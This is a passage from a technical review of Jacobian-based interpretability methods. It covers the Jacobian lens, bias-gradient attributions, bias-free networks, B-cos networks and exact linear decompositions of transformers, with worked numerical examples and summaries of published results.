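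Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next word. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either other lens's direction. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage because a method that anticipates the answer hides the steps that lead to it. The conclusion depends on the prompts, which they chose to have such steps.

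### Frozen attention, the present token and fewer texts

Several choices in the recipe could have been different, and Gurnee and colleagues tested some of the alternatives on Sonnet 4.5.

One variant freezes the attention weights during the backward pass, so that the Jacobian includes only the information that moves through the value vectors. Another computes only the effect on the current position, which makes the method more like the logit lens, and a third computes only the effect on later positions. Results were fairly consistent across the variants compared. Freezing attention sometimes increased the causal effect of the lens directions, so their effect doesn't seem to come from changing where the model attends. Stopping at the second-to-last layer, the default for Sonnet 4.5, gave slightly better readouts than going to the last.

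With ten texts, the lens already outperformed both alternatives, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought only modest gains. Even ten texts provide many Jacobians to average. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one, so ten such texts provide more than 80,000 matrices, though these are far from independent.

### Which directions survive the averaging

An average of many Jacobians needn't resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared the 100 largest singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the mean in four open language models, and found that the mean can differ greatly from its members. They then asked which input directions the mean preserves. For a direction v of length 1, the length of the mean response is a product of three factors:

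‖Jₗv‖ = size × agreement across positions × agreement across contexts.

The size is the average length of the response to v over all contexts and positions. Each agreement is the length of an average response divided by the average length of the responses, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the two contexts of the gated unit, a has size 0.731 and agreement 1, while b has size 0.393 and agreement 0. A direction can have a large effect everywhere and still be absent from the lens if its responses cancel in the average.

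This fits a result from Gurnee and colleagues. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, and "orange" became the top word in the lens at several layers. A topic that persists over many tokens would have high agreement across positions, unlike grammatical details that change with every word. The factorization also implies that a direction can matter to the lens even if it accounts for very little of the variance in the activations.

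Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory by training small two-layer transformers to predict the next token in an artificial task. The task has three hidden states, each moving around a ring, and the tokens reveal them only occasionally. When the states differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them by persistence in every training run. When they differed only in speed, the slower states ranked higher in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other.

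The result was noisier when the meaning of a token depended on the token before it. The ranking still matched the prediction, but for the state whose effect should have cancelled completely, agreement across contexts was much higher than in the theoretical model. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models.

Another account, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), uses Stein's lemma to treat the lens as an approximate least-squares fit that is systematically biased when the activations aren't Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues consider the Gaussian case a poor guide because a few coordinates of real activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

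### Independent tests

Wang and Reid measured how similar the Jacobians of different texts remain as the distance to the target layer grows. They divided the norm of the averaged Jacobian by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so that the identity matrix scores 1. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its input through the same 48 layers four times, individual Jacobians near the target layer scored about 1.3 to 1.5 and their average scored 1.24, so they were mostly similar across texts. Over a distance of more than one full loop, the averaged Jacobian scored between 0.13 and 0.3.

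An ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, had the same problem. The average over a distance of 39 layers scored 0.46, and the lens's top word matched the model's next token only 2% of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens recovered "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Evidently, a few directions remain consistent across texts even though most cancel in the average. Wang and Reid therefore judge a lens by whether it recovers a specific concept and whether changing the activation along the corresponding direction has the expected effect, rather than by how well it reproduces the whole state.

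On the same riddle, the averaged Jacobian from Ouro's second loop to its third lost the concept "Italy", although separate checks confirmed that both loops represented it. The predicted state was still closer to the true one than in Qwen, with a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 instead of 0.19. Similarly, a lens aimed at Ouro's final state returned only punctuation for the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop recovered meaningful words from the second loop on. A concept may be missing from a lens's output because the target layer is too far away, even if the model represents it.

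The Jacobian lens had less advantage over the logit lens in a test on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) looked for prompts where the model repeated a falsehood even though the true answer ranked high in its middle layers. The Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and the logit lens found 21, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). Both lenses were reading fairly late layers, where Gurnee and colleagues also found that the two converge.

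When Davide and Collovà removed the lens direction of the false answer, the model gave the correct one in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing a random direction or the direction of the true answer never produced the correct answer. The lens direction clearly influences the answer, but removing it also makes the false word harder to produce, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model was using the true answer all along.

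### General dispositions and single prompts

The gated unit also shows how an average Jacobian may not match the computation in any context. Let a = 2 in two contexts, with b = 1 in one and b = −1 in the other. The derivative with respect to a is 0.731 in the first and 0.269 in the second, so the average is 0.5. With b held fixed in each context, multiplying that context's derivative by a gives the true outputs, 1.462 and 0.538. Multiplying the average by a gives 1 for both. The average correctly describes the typical effect of a, but it removes the difference in the gate that makes the two outputs differ.

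In a language model, attention and gates determine much of what happens to an activation on a particular prompt, but the lens replaces all the later layers with the same matrix for every prompt. So the lens can list words that an activation tends to promote, including some the model won't use on this prompt, and leave out information the model does use. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked the model for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions.

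The lens also has limits that don't come from averaging. It has one vector per token, so it has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note this restriction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, and add that the readouts are informative mainly in the middle layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or hold it in a form that the averaged Jacobian misses.

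*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) averages over fewer contexts at a time. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. In the example with b = 1 and b = −1, averaging each context separately would give 0.731 and 0.269, the correct derivatives. But within any cluster of real activations, the Jacobians still differ from prompt to prompt.

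## ReLU networks, where the Jacobian is exact within a region

A ReLU network's Jacobian gives the exact effect of any input change that stays within a linear region. The output also includes a constant from the network's biases, and an attribution has to account for that constant.

### The affine formula

For a given input, a hidden layer with weights W and biases b turns the previous layer's output h into D(Wh + b), where the mask D is the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks the active units. For two hidden layers and a linear output layer, substituting each layer into the next gives

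f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

The masks stay the same throughout a linear region. The product in front of x is therefore the Jacobian, and the other three terms add up to a constant c:

f(x) = J(x)x + c(x).

*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) derives this formula for any number of layers. *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that it also covers the usual parts of an image classifier. A convolution is multiplication by a large matrix of mostly zeros, and max pooling is multiplication by a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the largest values. Batch normalization rescales and shifts each value using averages stored during training, so it acts as an affine layer. Its shifts contribute to c(x) even if the other layers have no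 biases.

For the unit ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), the Jacobian is (2, −1) and J·x is 4 − 1 = 3. Adding the bias part, −1, gives the output, 2. At (3, 1), in the same region, J·x is 5 and the bias part is still −1, so the output is 4. Beyond the region's boundary, both parts are zero.

### How much the constant matters

Li and colleagues classified test images using only J(x)x or only c(x), and compared the accuracy with that of the full network.

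| Network | Images | J(x)x alone | c(x) alone | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet300 | handwritten digits | 97.9% | 18.3% | 98.2% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 37.8% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | 18.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 5.6% | 58.9% | 76.7% |

They conclude that the constant dominates the predictions of the larger networks, and they trace most of it to batch normalization. This is a serious problem for gradient × input, which attributes only J(x)x. The networks can still use the image through the constant, which is fixed only within one region and depends on the masks, which depend on the image. If c(x) were the same for all images, it would always favour the same class and could not reach 87.6% on a dataset with ten classes.

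The split between J·x and the bias part depends on which input value counts as zero, as gradient × input scores do. Suppose we replace x₁ in the example with u = x₁ − 1 and adjust the bias so that the unit computes the same function. The unit becomes ReLU(2u − x₂ + 1), and the input (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). The output is still 2, but J·x is now 1 and the bias part is +1.

### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the biases their own scores. In the affine formula, the factor in front of each bias is the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. For a single output, the formula becomes

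f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ.

The first sum is gradient × input. Srinivas and Fleuret call the terms of the second sum bias-gradients. One backward pass computes the derivatives for both sums. In the example, the contributions are 4 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias.

Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as the baseline, gave the two inputs 2.667 and −0.667. It has no separate entry for the bias, so it spreads the −1 over the inputs, subtracting 1.333 from x₁'s share and adding 0.333 to x₂'s. These shares change as the input moves within the region, because they depend on where the path from the baseline crosses the boundary. The input gradient and the bias-gradients are constant within the region and still account for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a method that scores only the inputs cannot, in general, do both.

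They also use bias-gradients to explain saturated functions such as min(x, 5), which a network can compute as 5 − ReLU(5 − x). At x = 8, the outer 5 gets credit for the whole output and x gets none. This is reasonable, since a small change in x would leave the output at 5.

At x = 3, the same network's output is the sum of 3 from x, 5 from the outer bias and −5 from the inner one. The network x − ReLU(x − 5) computes the same function, but its only bias contributes 0 at x = 3. The biases contribute a total of 0 in both networks because that total equals f(x) − J(x)x, which depends only on the function. The individual bias-gradients also depend on how the network computes the function.

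The decomposition extends to smooth activation functions if we add what Srinivas and Fleuret call implicit biases. An implicit bias is the activation function's output minus its slope times its input z, so completeness holds by definition. At z = 1, SiLU outputs 0.731 and has a slope of 0.928, so the implicit bias is −0.197. Li and colleagues avoid the extra term by replacing the activation function with a fixed factor, the output divided by z, which is 0.731 here. The resulting matrix is also exact at that input, but it is no longer the Jacobian.

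### From bias-gradients to a saliency map

A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position of the image, but the derivative with respect to that bias differs between positions. The bias-gradients of each channel therefore form a small image. Each entry depends on a patch of pixels, and Srinivas and Fleuret interpret it as the importance of that patch.

To get a single map, FullGrad takes the absolute values for each channel, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges the result to the size of the input. It then adds the maps of all channels to the gradient × input map, which is processed in the same way. The values in the final map no longer add up to the network's output.

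In one test, researchers blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs. The output of a VGG-16 network changed less when they used FullGrad's scores than when they used scores from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, a method based on late-layer activations. These results support FullGrad's processed map rather than the exact decomposition behind it. The processing affects performance, since FullGrad worked better without the absolute values on a task that requires removing the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3.

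*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* challenges the use of biases in these maps, because a bias-gradient multiplies the derivative by a bias that is the same for every image. The paper replaces the bias with the unit's activation, which measures how strongly a feature is present. At any layer, the products of activation and derivative, plus the bias-gradients of the later layers, add up to the class score. A network with L layers thus has L + 1 exact decompositions, one for each layer and one for the input. In the paper's tests, maps built from activations were better than FullGrad's.

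### Euler's theorem

For some functions, J(x)x is a fixed multiple of the output. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ:

f(αx) = αᵏf(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to α gives J(αx)x = kαᵏ⁻¹f(x). Setting α = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

J(x)x = k·f(x).

For a single output, the gradient × input scores therefore add up to k times the output. Doubling both inputs of the product ab quadruples it, so k = 2 and its two scores add up to 2ab.

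A ReLU network without biases has k = 1. Doubling a layer's input doubles its weighted sums and their ReLU outputs, so the output of the whole network doubles too. The Jacobian times the input then equals the output, with no constant term. Without its bias, the example unit outputs ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3 at (2, 1), which equals J·x. Scaling the input by a positive number α doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the Jacobian is the same at x and at αx.

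Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, use homogeneity to compute Integrated Gradients without an integral. If a network is homogeneous of degree k ≥ 1 and the baseline is all zeros, the gradient at a fraction t of the way to x is tᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The integral of tᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input divided by k. A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so the two methods give the same attributions.

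### Normalization has degree zero

Doubling the input of RMSNorm doesn't change its output, except for the effect of a small constant that the divisor includes to prevent division by zero. Without this constant, k = 0 and J(x)x = 0.

For x = (3, 4), where the output without the learned constants is (0.849, 1.131), the Jacobian has the rows

- (0.181, −0.136)
- (−0.136, 0.102)

Multiplying the first row by x gives 0.543 − 0.543 = 0, and the second row also gives 0. The Jacobian is correct, since lengthening the vector doesn't change the output. But the gradient × input scores of 0.543 and −0.543 don't account for the first output, 0.849. Adding a stabilizing constant of 10⁻⁶ barely helps, because J·x is then only about 0.00000008 times the output.

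A function that adds its input to the normalized input has no single degree. At (3, 4) it outputs (3.849, 5.131), but J·x is (3, 4), which omits the normalized part entirely. Transformer layers have a similar structure, since each adds the result of a normalized branch to its input. Batch normalization doesn't cause this problem at test time because its divisors are stored and don't depend on the input.

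### Training without biases

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* found that setting the biases to zero in over 20 trained ImageNet classifiers destroyed the accuracy of those with batch normalization, while only one of the others lost more than 1%. Further training can repair most of the damage. A ResNet-50 whose biases were gradually reduced to zero recovered more than 99% of its original performance.

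Before this change, the network's score for "gazelle" on one photograph was 18.3, while the sum of each activation times its derivative was negative at many layers. Afterwards, the score and the sum at every layer were both 20.2, as Euler's theorem requires. The attribution maps became more accurate, but the best saliency maps from the network did not improve. The paper concludes that completeness isn't essential for interpretability.

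Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five. Removing the biases lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16, and from 92.6% to 91.1% for a variant of ResNet-50. In the networks with biases, gradient × input differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average. Without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%, and it came from approximating the integral.

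A network without biases also makes the same prediction when all pixel values shrink by the same factor. Lowering the contrast this way sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but left the bias-free version unaffected. A drawback of removing biases is that the output for an all-zero input is always zero, so a classifier must give every class the same probability for that input. Hesse and colleagues advise testing whether a model can do without biases before relying on the method.

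### Denoisers as adaptive filters

Bias-free networks are useful for removing noise from images. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) studied denoisers that aren't given the noise level. Ordinary networks worked well at the noise levels used in training but failed at higher ones, where the constant c grew sharply. A network without biases, trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 (for pixel values from 0 to 255), still performed well at 90. Mohan and colleagues suspect that the constant makes ordinary networks fail, but they acknowledge that their results don't fully explain why removing it works so well.

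A denoiser outputs an image, so its Jacobian has one row per output pixel. In a bias-free network, each output pixel is exactly a weighted sum of the noisy input pixels, with the entries of its row as the weights. Mohan and colleagues therefore interpret each row as a filter that the network has adapted to the image. The weights in each filter add up to one, although a few are negative. In smooth areas the filter averages over many neighbouring pixels, and near an edge it mostly uses pixels on one side of the edge. The filters become wider as the noise gets stronger.

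Most singular values of the whole Jacobian are close to zero, and for the others the left and right singular vectors nearly coincide. The network therefore keeps the part of the noisy image that lies in a low-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. This subspace contains almost all of the clean image, and its effective dimension is roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Mohan and colleagues warn that the Jacobian describes the network only very locally, since a small change to the image switches some units on or off and changes the matrix.

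Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, compare such Jacobians with a theoretical ideal. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Its Jacobian is

J(y) = Cov[x | y]/σ²,

where y is the noisy image and x the clean one. Entry (i, j) therefore measures how strongly the remaining uncertainty about pixel i is linked to the uncertainty about pixel j. This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and the Jacobians of trained denoisers come close to that. The output is then a sum of the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue and by the amount of it in the noisy image. An eigenvalue near 1 keeps a pattern, while one near 0 removes it.

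The comparison can also reveal a network's weaknesses. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on pictures of disks that differed in only five ways: two coordinates, size and two brightness values. When the noise is weak, the ideal Jacobian has five eigenvalues that aren't close to zero. The network's Jacobian had more, and the extra eigenvectors were wave patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background. The network failed to remove noise in these patterns, which made its error larger than necessary. The researchers found similar patterns in denoisers for photographs of faces, where they appear to help.

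Researchers still build denoisers this way. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the bias-free design to a newer convolutional architecture.

### Gene contributions in Glass Box UMAP

UMAP draws data with many features as a map, usually in two dimensions, with similar items close together. Biologists use it to display cells according to the activity of thousands of genes. Glass Box UMAP's *Methodology* describes a network that computes the map coordinates and has no biases. Its activation function, PReLU, multiplies negative values by a learned constant instead of setting them to zero, which also gives k = 1. The contribution of gene j to coordinate i is Jᵢⱼxⱼ, and the contributions add up to the coordinate, apart from a rounding error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

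For large datasets, the software first subtracts the mean μ of each gene and compresses the data with a matrix P. The coordinates are then JP(x − μ), where J is the Jacobian of the network that follows. The contributions add up to the coordinates only if we multiply by x − μ, so a gene with average activity contributes nothing. The subtraction acts as a bias before the first layer and makes the average cell the reference point instead of the all-zero cell. The individual coordinates also have little meaning. UMAP's objective depends on the distances between points, so rotating the map doesn't change the objective, but it mixes the contributions to the two coordinates.

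Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) proposes averaging the contributions over all cells of one type to find the genes that place that type on the map. It also reports a test in which researchers trained a bias-free network to predict a simulated trait, whose genetic effects were known, from genetic variants. Averaging the Jacobian over the test data accurately recovered the effect of each variant, and averaging it separately for each combination of two variants recovered their interactions. Recovering known effects is better evidence than a small reconstruction error, which follows from k = 1 regardless of what the network has learned. However, real traits may not follow the simulated rules.

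### B-cos networks

The exact matrix of an ordinary ReLU network often looks like noise when researchers plot it as an image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the network so that its matrix would be easier to read. Their basic unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

|cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ · (w·x),

where θ is the angle between w and x, and B is a fixed number of at least 1. For B = 1 the unit is linear. For larger B, its output is small unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, and it can never exceed the length of x. Training for large outputs on the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the input.

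If we treat the factor |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ as a constant, each layer is a matrix multiplication. The product of these matrices, W(x), satisfies f(x) = W(x)x exactly. Multiplying each entry of W(x) by the corresponding input gives that input's contribution to an output.

W(x) is not the Jacobian when B is greater than 1, because the Jacobian also includes how the angle between w and x changes with x. For B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

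| | Matrix | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W(x) | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Jacobian | (0.984, −0.288) | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |

The unit is homogeneous of degree 1, so the Jacobian also reproduces the output, but only the Jacobian gives the effect of a small change in the input. For example, increasing x₂ from 4 to 4.1 turns the input away from w and lowers the output by about 0.028, even though x₂'s entry in W(x) is zero.

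B-cos networks have no biases inside their layers, so a black pixel would get no credit. Böhle and colleagues therefore give each pixel six values, r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, which can't all be zero. They report that B-cos networks are about as accurate as ordinary networks on ImageNet, and that their contribution maps outperformed other explanation methods in their tests. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, extend the design to networks that process graphs, such as molecules, with a small loss of accuracy. They obtain W(x) with a single forward and backward pass. The backward pass has to treat the cosine factors as constants, because otherwise it would return the Jacobian.

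## Exact linear maps of a transformer at a single input

Treating the cosine factors of a B-cos network as constants gives an exact matrix. The same step works for the gates, attention layers and normalization layers of an ordinary transformer. A smooth activation function is the simplest case.

### Tangent and secant slopes

GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = 1 it outputs 0.841. Two different slopes describe the function at this point:

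- The tangent slope is the derivative, Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At z = 1 it is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083.
- The secant slope is the output divided by the input, which for GELU is Φ(z). At z = 1 it is 0.841, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve.

The Jacobian uses the tangent slope, and an exact linear decomposition uses the secant slope. By definition, the secant slope times the input gives the output. At z = 1, the tangent slope times the input gives 1.083, which is 0.242 too much. For small changes, however, the tangent slope is more accurate. Raising z from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.109 to the output. The tangent slope predicts 0.108 and the secant slope predicts 0.084.

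The two slopes can have opposite signs. At z = −1, GELU outputs −0.159, so the secant slope is 0.159, but the tangent slope is −0.083. Raising z from −1 to −0.9 lowers the output by 0.007.

For ReLU, the tangent and secant slopes are the same, so applying the Jacobian of a ReLU network without biases to the input reproduces the network's output. For smooth activation functions, Li and colleagues use the secant slope as the fixed factor.

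The secant slope is useful only if the activation function is zero at zero. The sigmoid outputs 0.5025 at z = 0.01, so its secant slope is about 50 there and undefined at z = 0. This doesn't matter when the sigmoid serves as a gate, because its output then multiplies another number.

### From one activation to a whole transformer

We can treat gates and normalization the same way, by holding one factor at the value it had when the network processed the input. The Jacobian of the resulting computation is the frozen Jacobian.

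For the gated unit a·sigmoid(b) at a = 2, b = 1, we hold the gate at 0.731. The frozen Jacobian is (0.731, 0), so a contributes the entire output of 1.462 and b contributes nothing, even though changing b would change the output. For RMSNorm at (3, 4), we hold the divisor at 3.54. The frozen Jacobian is 0.283 times the identity matrix, and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives the correct output, (0.849, 1.131), whereas multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by (3, 4) gives zero.

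In a full transformer, every intermediate vector becomes a sum of matrices times token embeddings. Suppose that the vector at position t, before some layer, is Σᵢ Mₜᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. This holds at the start, where Mₜₜ is the identity and the other matrices are zero. The layer then changes the matrices in four steps:

1. RMSNorm multiplies the vector at each position s by a diagonal matrix Nₛ, which contains the learned constants divided by the root mean square. Mₛᵢ becomes NₛMₛᵢ.
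2. Attention takes a weighted sum over positions. With constant weights αₜₛ, the matrix for token i becomes Σₛ αₜₛW_OW_VNₛMₛᵢ, where W_V computes the values and W_O maps them back to the residual stream. A layer with several attention heads adds up one such sum per head.
3. The layer adds this result to its input, so the new matrix is Mₜᵢ plus the sum from step 2.
4. The MLP, which processes each position separately, normalizes the vector again and multiplies it by W_down·Dₜ·W_up, where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of constant gate values. The layer adds this result as well.

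Every step produces another sum of the same form. After the last layer and the final normalization, the output at the last position is

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ,

with one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each token. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, prove this by the same induction for transformers with ReLU activations. Their models have biases, so their sum also includes a matrix for each bias vector.

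In the earlier example of an attention layer, each embedding is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the second token's attention weights are 0.881 on the first token and 0.119 on itself. Its output is 0.881 × 3 + 0.119 × 1 = 2.76, of which the first token contributes 2.64 and the second 0.12.

### Golden's detached Jacobian

Automatic differentiation can compute these matrices without tracking each layer separately. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) used PyTorch's detach operation, which leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. Golden detached the attention weights, the divisors in the normalization layers and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions. In a SwiGLU layer, for example, this freezes the SiLU branch and keeps the linear branch. Freezing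 a different factor would give another exact matrix. The backward pass then returns the frozen Jacobian, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, while the model's weights and predictions stay the same.

The final version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in October 2025. It applies the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the largest being Qwen 3 14B, and to several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. These models have no biases in their linear layers, so the sum has no constant term.

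In double precision, the frozen Jacobian reproduces the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The typical error is on the order of 10⁻¹⁴, about 45 times the gap between 1 and the next larger double-precision number. Golden earlier found errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. Since the error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, it almost certainly comes from rounding. The algebra guarantees an exact result, so the small error confirms that the software freezes the right factors.

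For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying Qwen 3 14B's ordinary Jacobian by the input gives a vector far from the model's true output. Euler's theorem guarantees a match only for networks that are homogeneous of degree 1, and a transformer isn't.

In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 coordinates, so the eight matrices for an eight-token prompt have about 75 million entries in total. Computing them took around 10 seconds in single precision, and around 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in double precision. For longer prompts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the singular vectors with the largest singular values from products of the matrix with vectors, without building the matrix. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 singular vectors for each token in prompts of up to 100 tokens, or only the top one for more than 400 tokens.

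### Singular vectors and rank

For the bridge prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden translates the singular vectors of each token's frozen Jacobian into words by finding their best-matching tokens. The output directions match "most" and "first", and the input directions match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the prompt.

The same procedure works for the output of any layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only" for this prompt, the words become intelligible from about layer 25. Most relate to bridges, highways and exits, and the predicted word becomes more prominent in later layers. The lists also include "Saddam", "Elvis" and "Saskatchewan". A reader who already knows the prompt can easily find a pattern in such lists, so they are weak evidence about how the model arrives at its prediction.

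Golden measures the dimension of each matrix by its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. In a matrix with a stable rank of 1.01, the largest singular value accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the computation.

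This conclusion also depends on the embedding. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, which gives a stable rank of 1.01. If the embedding has components of 0.05 and 1 along the two corresponding input directions, the first direction contributes 0.5 to the output and the second contributes 1. Showing that a few directions are enough requires reconstructing the output from them and measuring the error.

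Low rank may also come partly from the architecture. In *Patch Attention Wisely*, Chen, Chen and Wang (2026) study a simplified attention model that forecasts a time series from its recent history, divided into segments of equal length. The forecast is a weighted sum of past observations. If the weights are arranged in a matrix with one row per segment, its rank can't exceed the number of attention heads, regardless of the input or what the model has learned. For 512 observations in segments of 16, a model with four heads has a 32 × 16 matrix of rank at most 4. This bound doesn't apply to Golden's matrices, which have a different form, but comparing those matrices in trained and untrained models would show how much of their low rank is due to learning.

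### Why "pointwise linear" replaced "locally linear"

The first version of Golden's paper described language models as locally linear, and the final version describes them as pointwise linear. The frozen Jacobian of a transformer is exact only at the embeddings for which we compute it, whereas a ReLU network's affine function holds throughout a linear region.

It isn't even the best linear approximation near that point. Write the network as f(x) = A(x)x, where A(x) is the frozen Jacobian at x. If x changes by a small vector h, the product rule gives

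J(x)h = A(x)h + (change in A)x.

The frozen Jacobian accounts for only the A(x)h part of the output's change. The other part is also proportional to h, so the relative error doesn't shrink as h does. For GELU at z = 1, the frozen slope misses about 22% of the effect of even the smallest change. The term "locally linear" could therefore mislead readers into using this matrix to predict the effects of small changes, which requires the ordinary Jacobian.

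Golden explains that the frozen Jacobian would be very different a short distance away, and that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. But replacing one token with another usually moves the embedding much further than a small perturbation does, and the frozen matrix doesn't predict the effect of that change either. In the attention example, x₁ contributes 2.64 of the output of 2.76 under the frozen matrix, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 2.03, because much of the attention moves from the first token to the second.

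### Steering with a matrix from another prompt

Golden also uses the frozen Jacobian to steer a model's output. The first step is to compute the matrices at an intermediate layer L for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model would continue with "Bridge". Golden then multiplies them by the embeddings of a new prompt and mixes the result into the model's activation for that prompt:

new activation = λ·h_L(x_new) + (1 − λ)·J_L⁺(x_steer)·x_new.

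Here h_L(x_new) is the normal activation and λ sets the strength of the intervention. The remaining layers run as usual.

Steering requires applying the matrices to a different input from the one where they are exact. Multiplying them by the embeddings of "The Golden Gate", the phrase they were computed for, would only return the activation the model already had. Multiplying them by another phrase's embeddings applies the attention weights, gates and divisors from "The Golden Gate" to that phrase. The model would not compute the resulting vector for either phrase.

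The paper reports three pilot examples. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about a trip to Arizona, named a Grand Canyon trail after the bridge. Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about New York, invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

Golden regards these results as validation that the frozen Jacobian captures semantic representations, but they may have a simpler explanation. If a matrix is close to rank one, it is approximately s·uvᵀ, where s is a number and u and v are vectors of length 1. Multiplying it by any new embedding x then gives approximately s(v·x)u, which is a multiple of u. In that case the method does little more than add a fixed vector associated with the bridge, with a strength and sign that depend on the prompt. Adding a fixed vector is already a common way to steer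 language models. Comparing the two methods on many prompts would show whether the full matrix has any advantage.

### The missing attention term

For attention, we can work out the part that the frozen Jacobian leaves out. Let the output at token r be Σᵢ αᵣᵢWxᵢ, where W combines the value and output matrices. A small change in the embeddings changes the output by

Σᵢ αᵣᵢW·δxᵢ + Σᵢ δαᵣᵢ·Wxᵢ.

The frozen Jacobian gives the first sum, in which the weights stay the same. The second sum is the effect of changing the weights. If sᵢ is the score that the softmax converts into the weight αᵣᵢ, differentiating the softmax gives

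δαᵣᵢ = αᵣᵢ(δsᵢ − Σⱼ αᵣⱼδsⱼ).

With μ as the attention-weighted average of the embeddings, the second sum becomes

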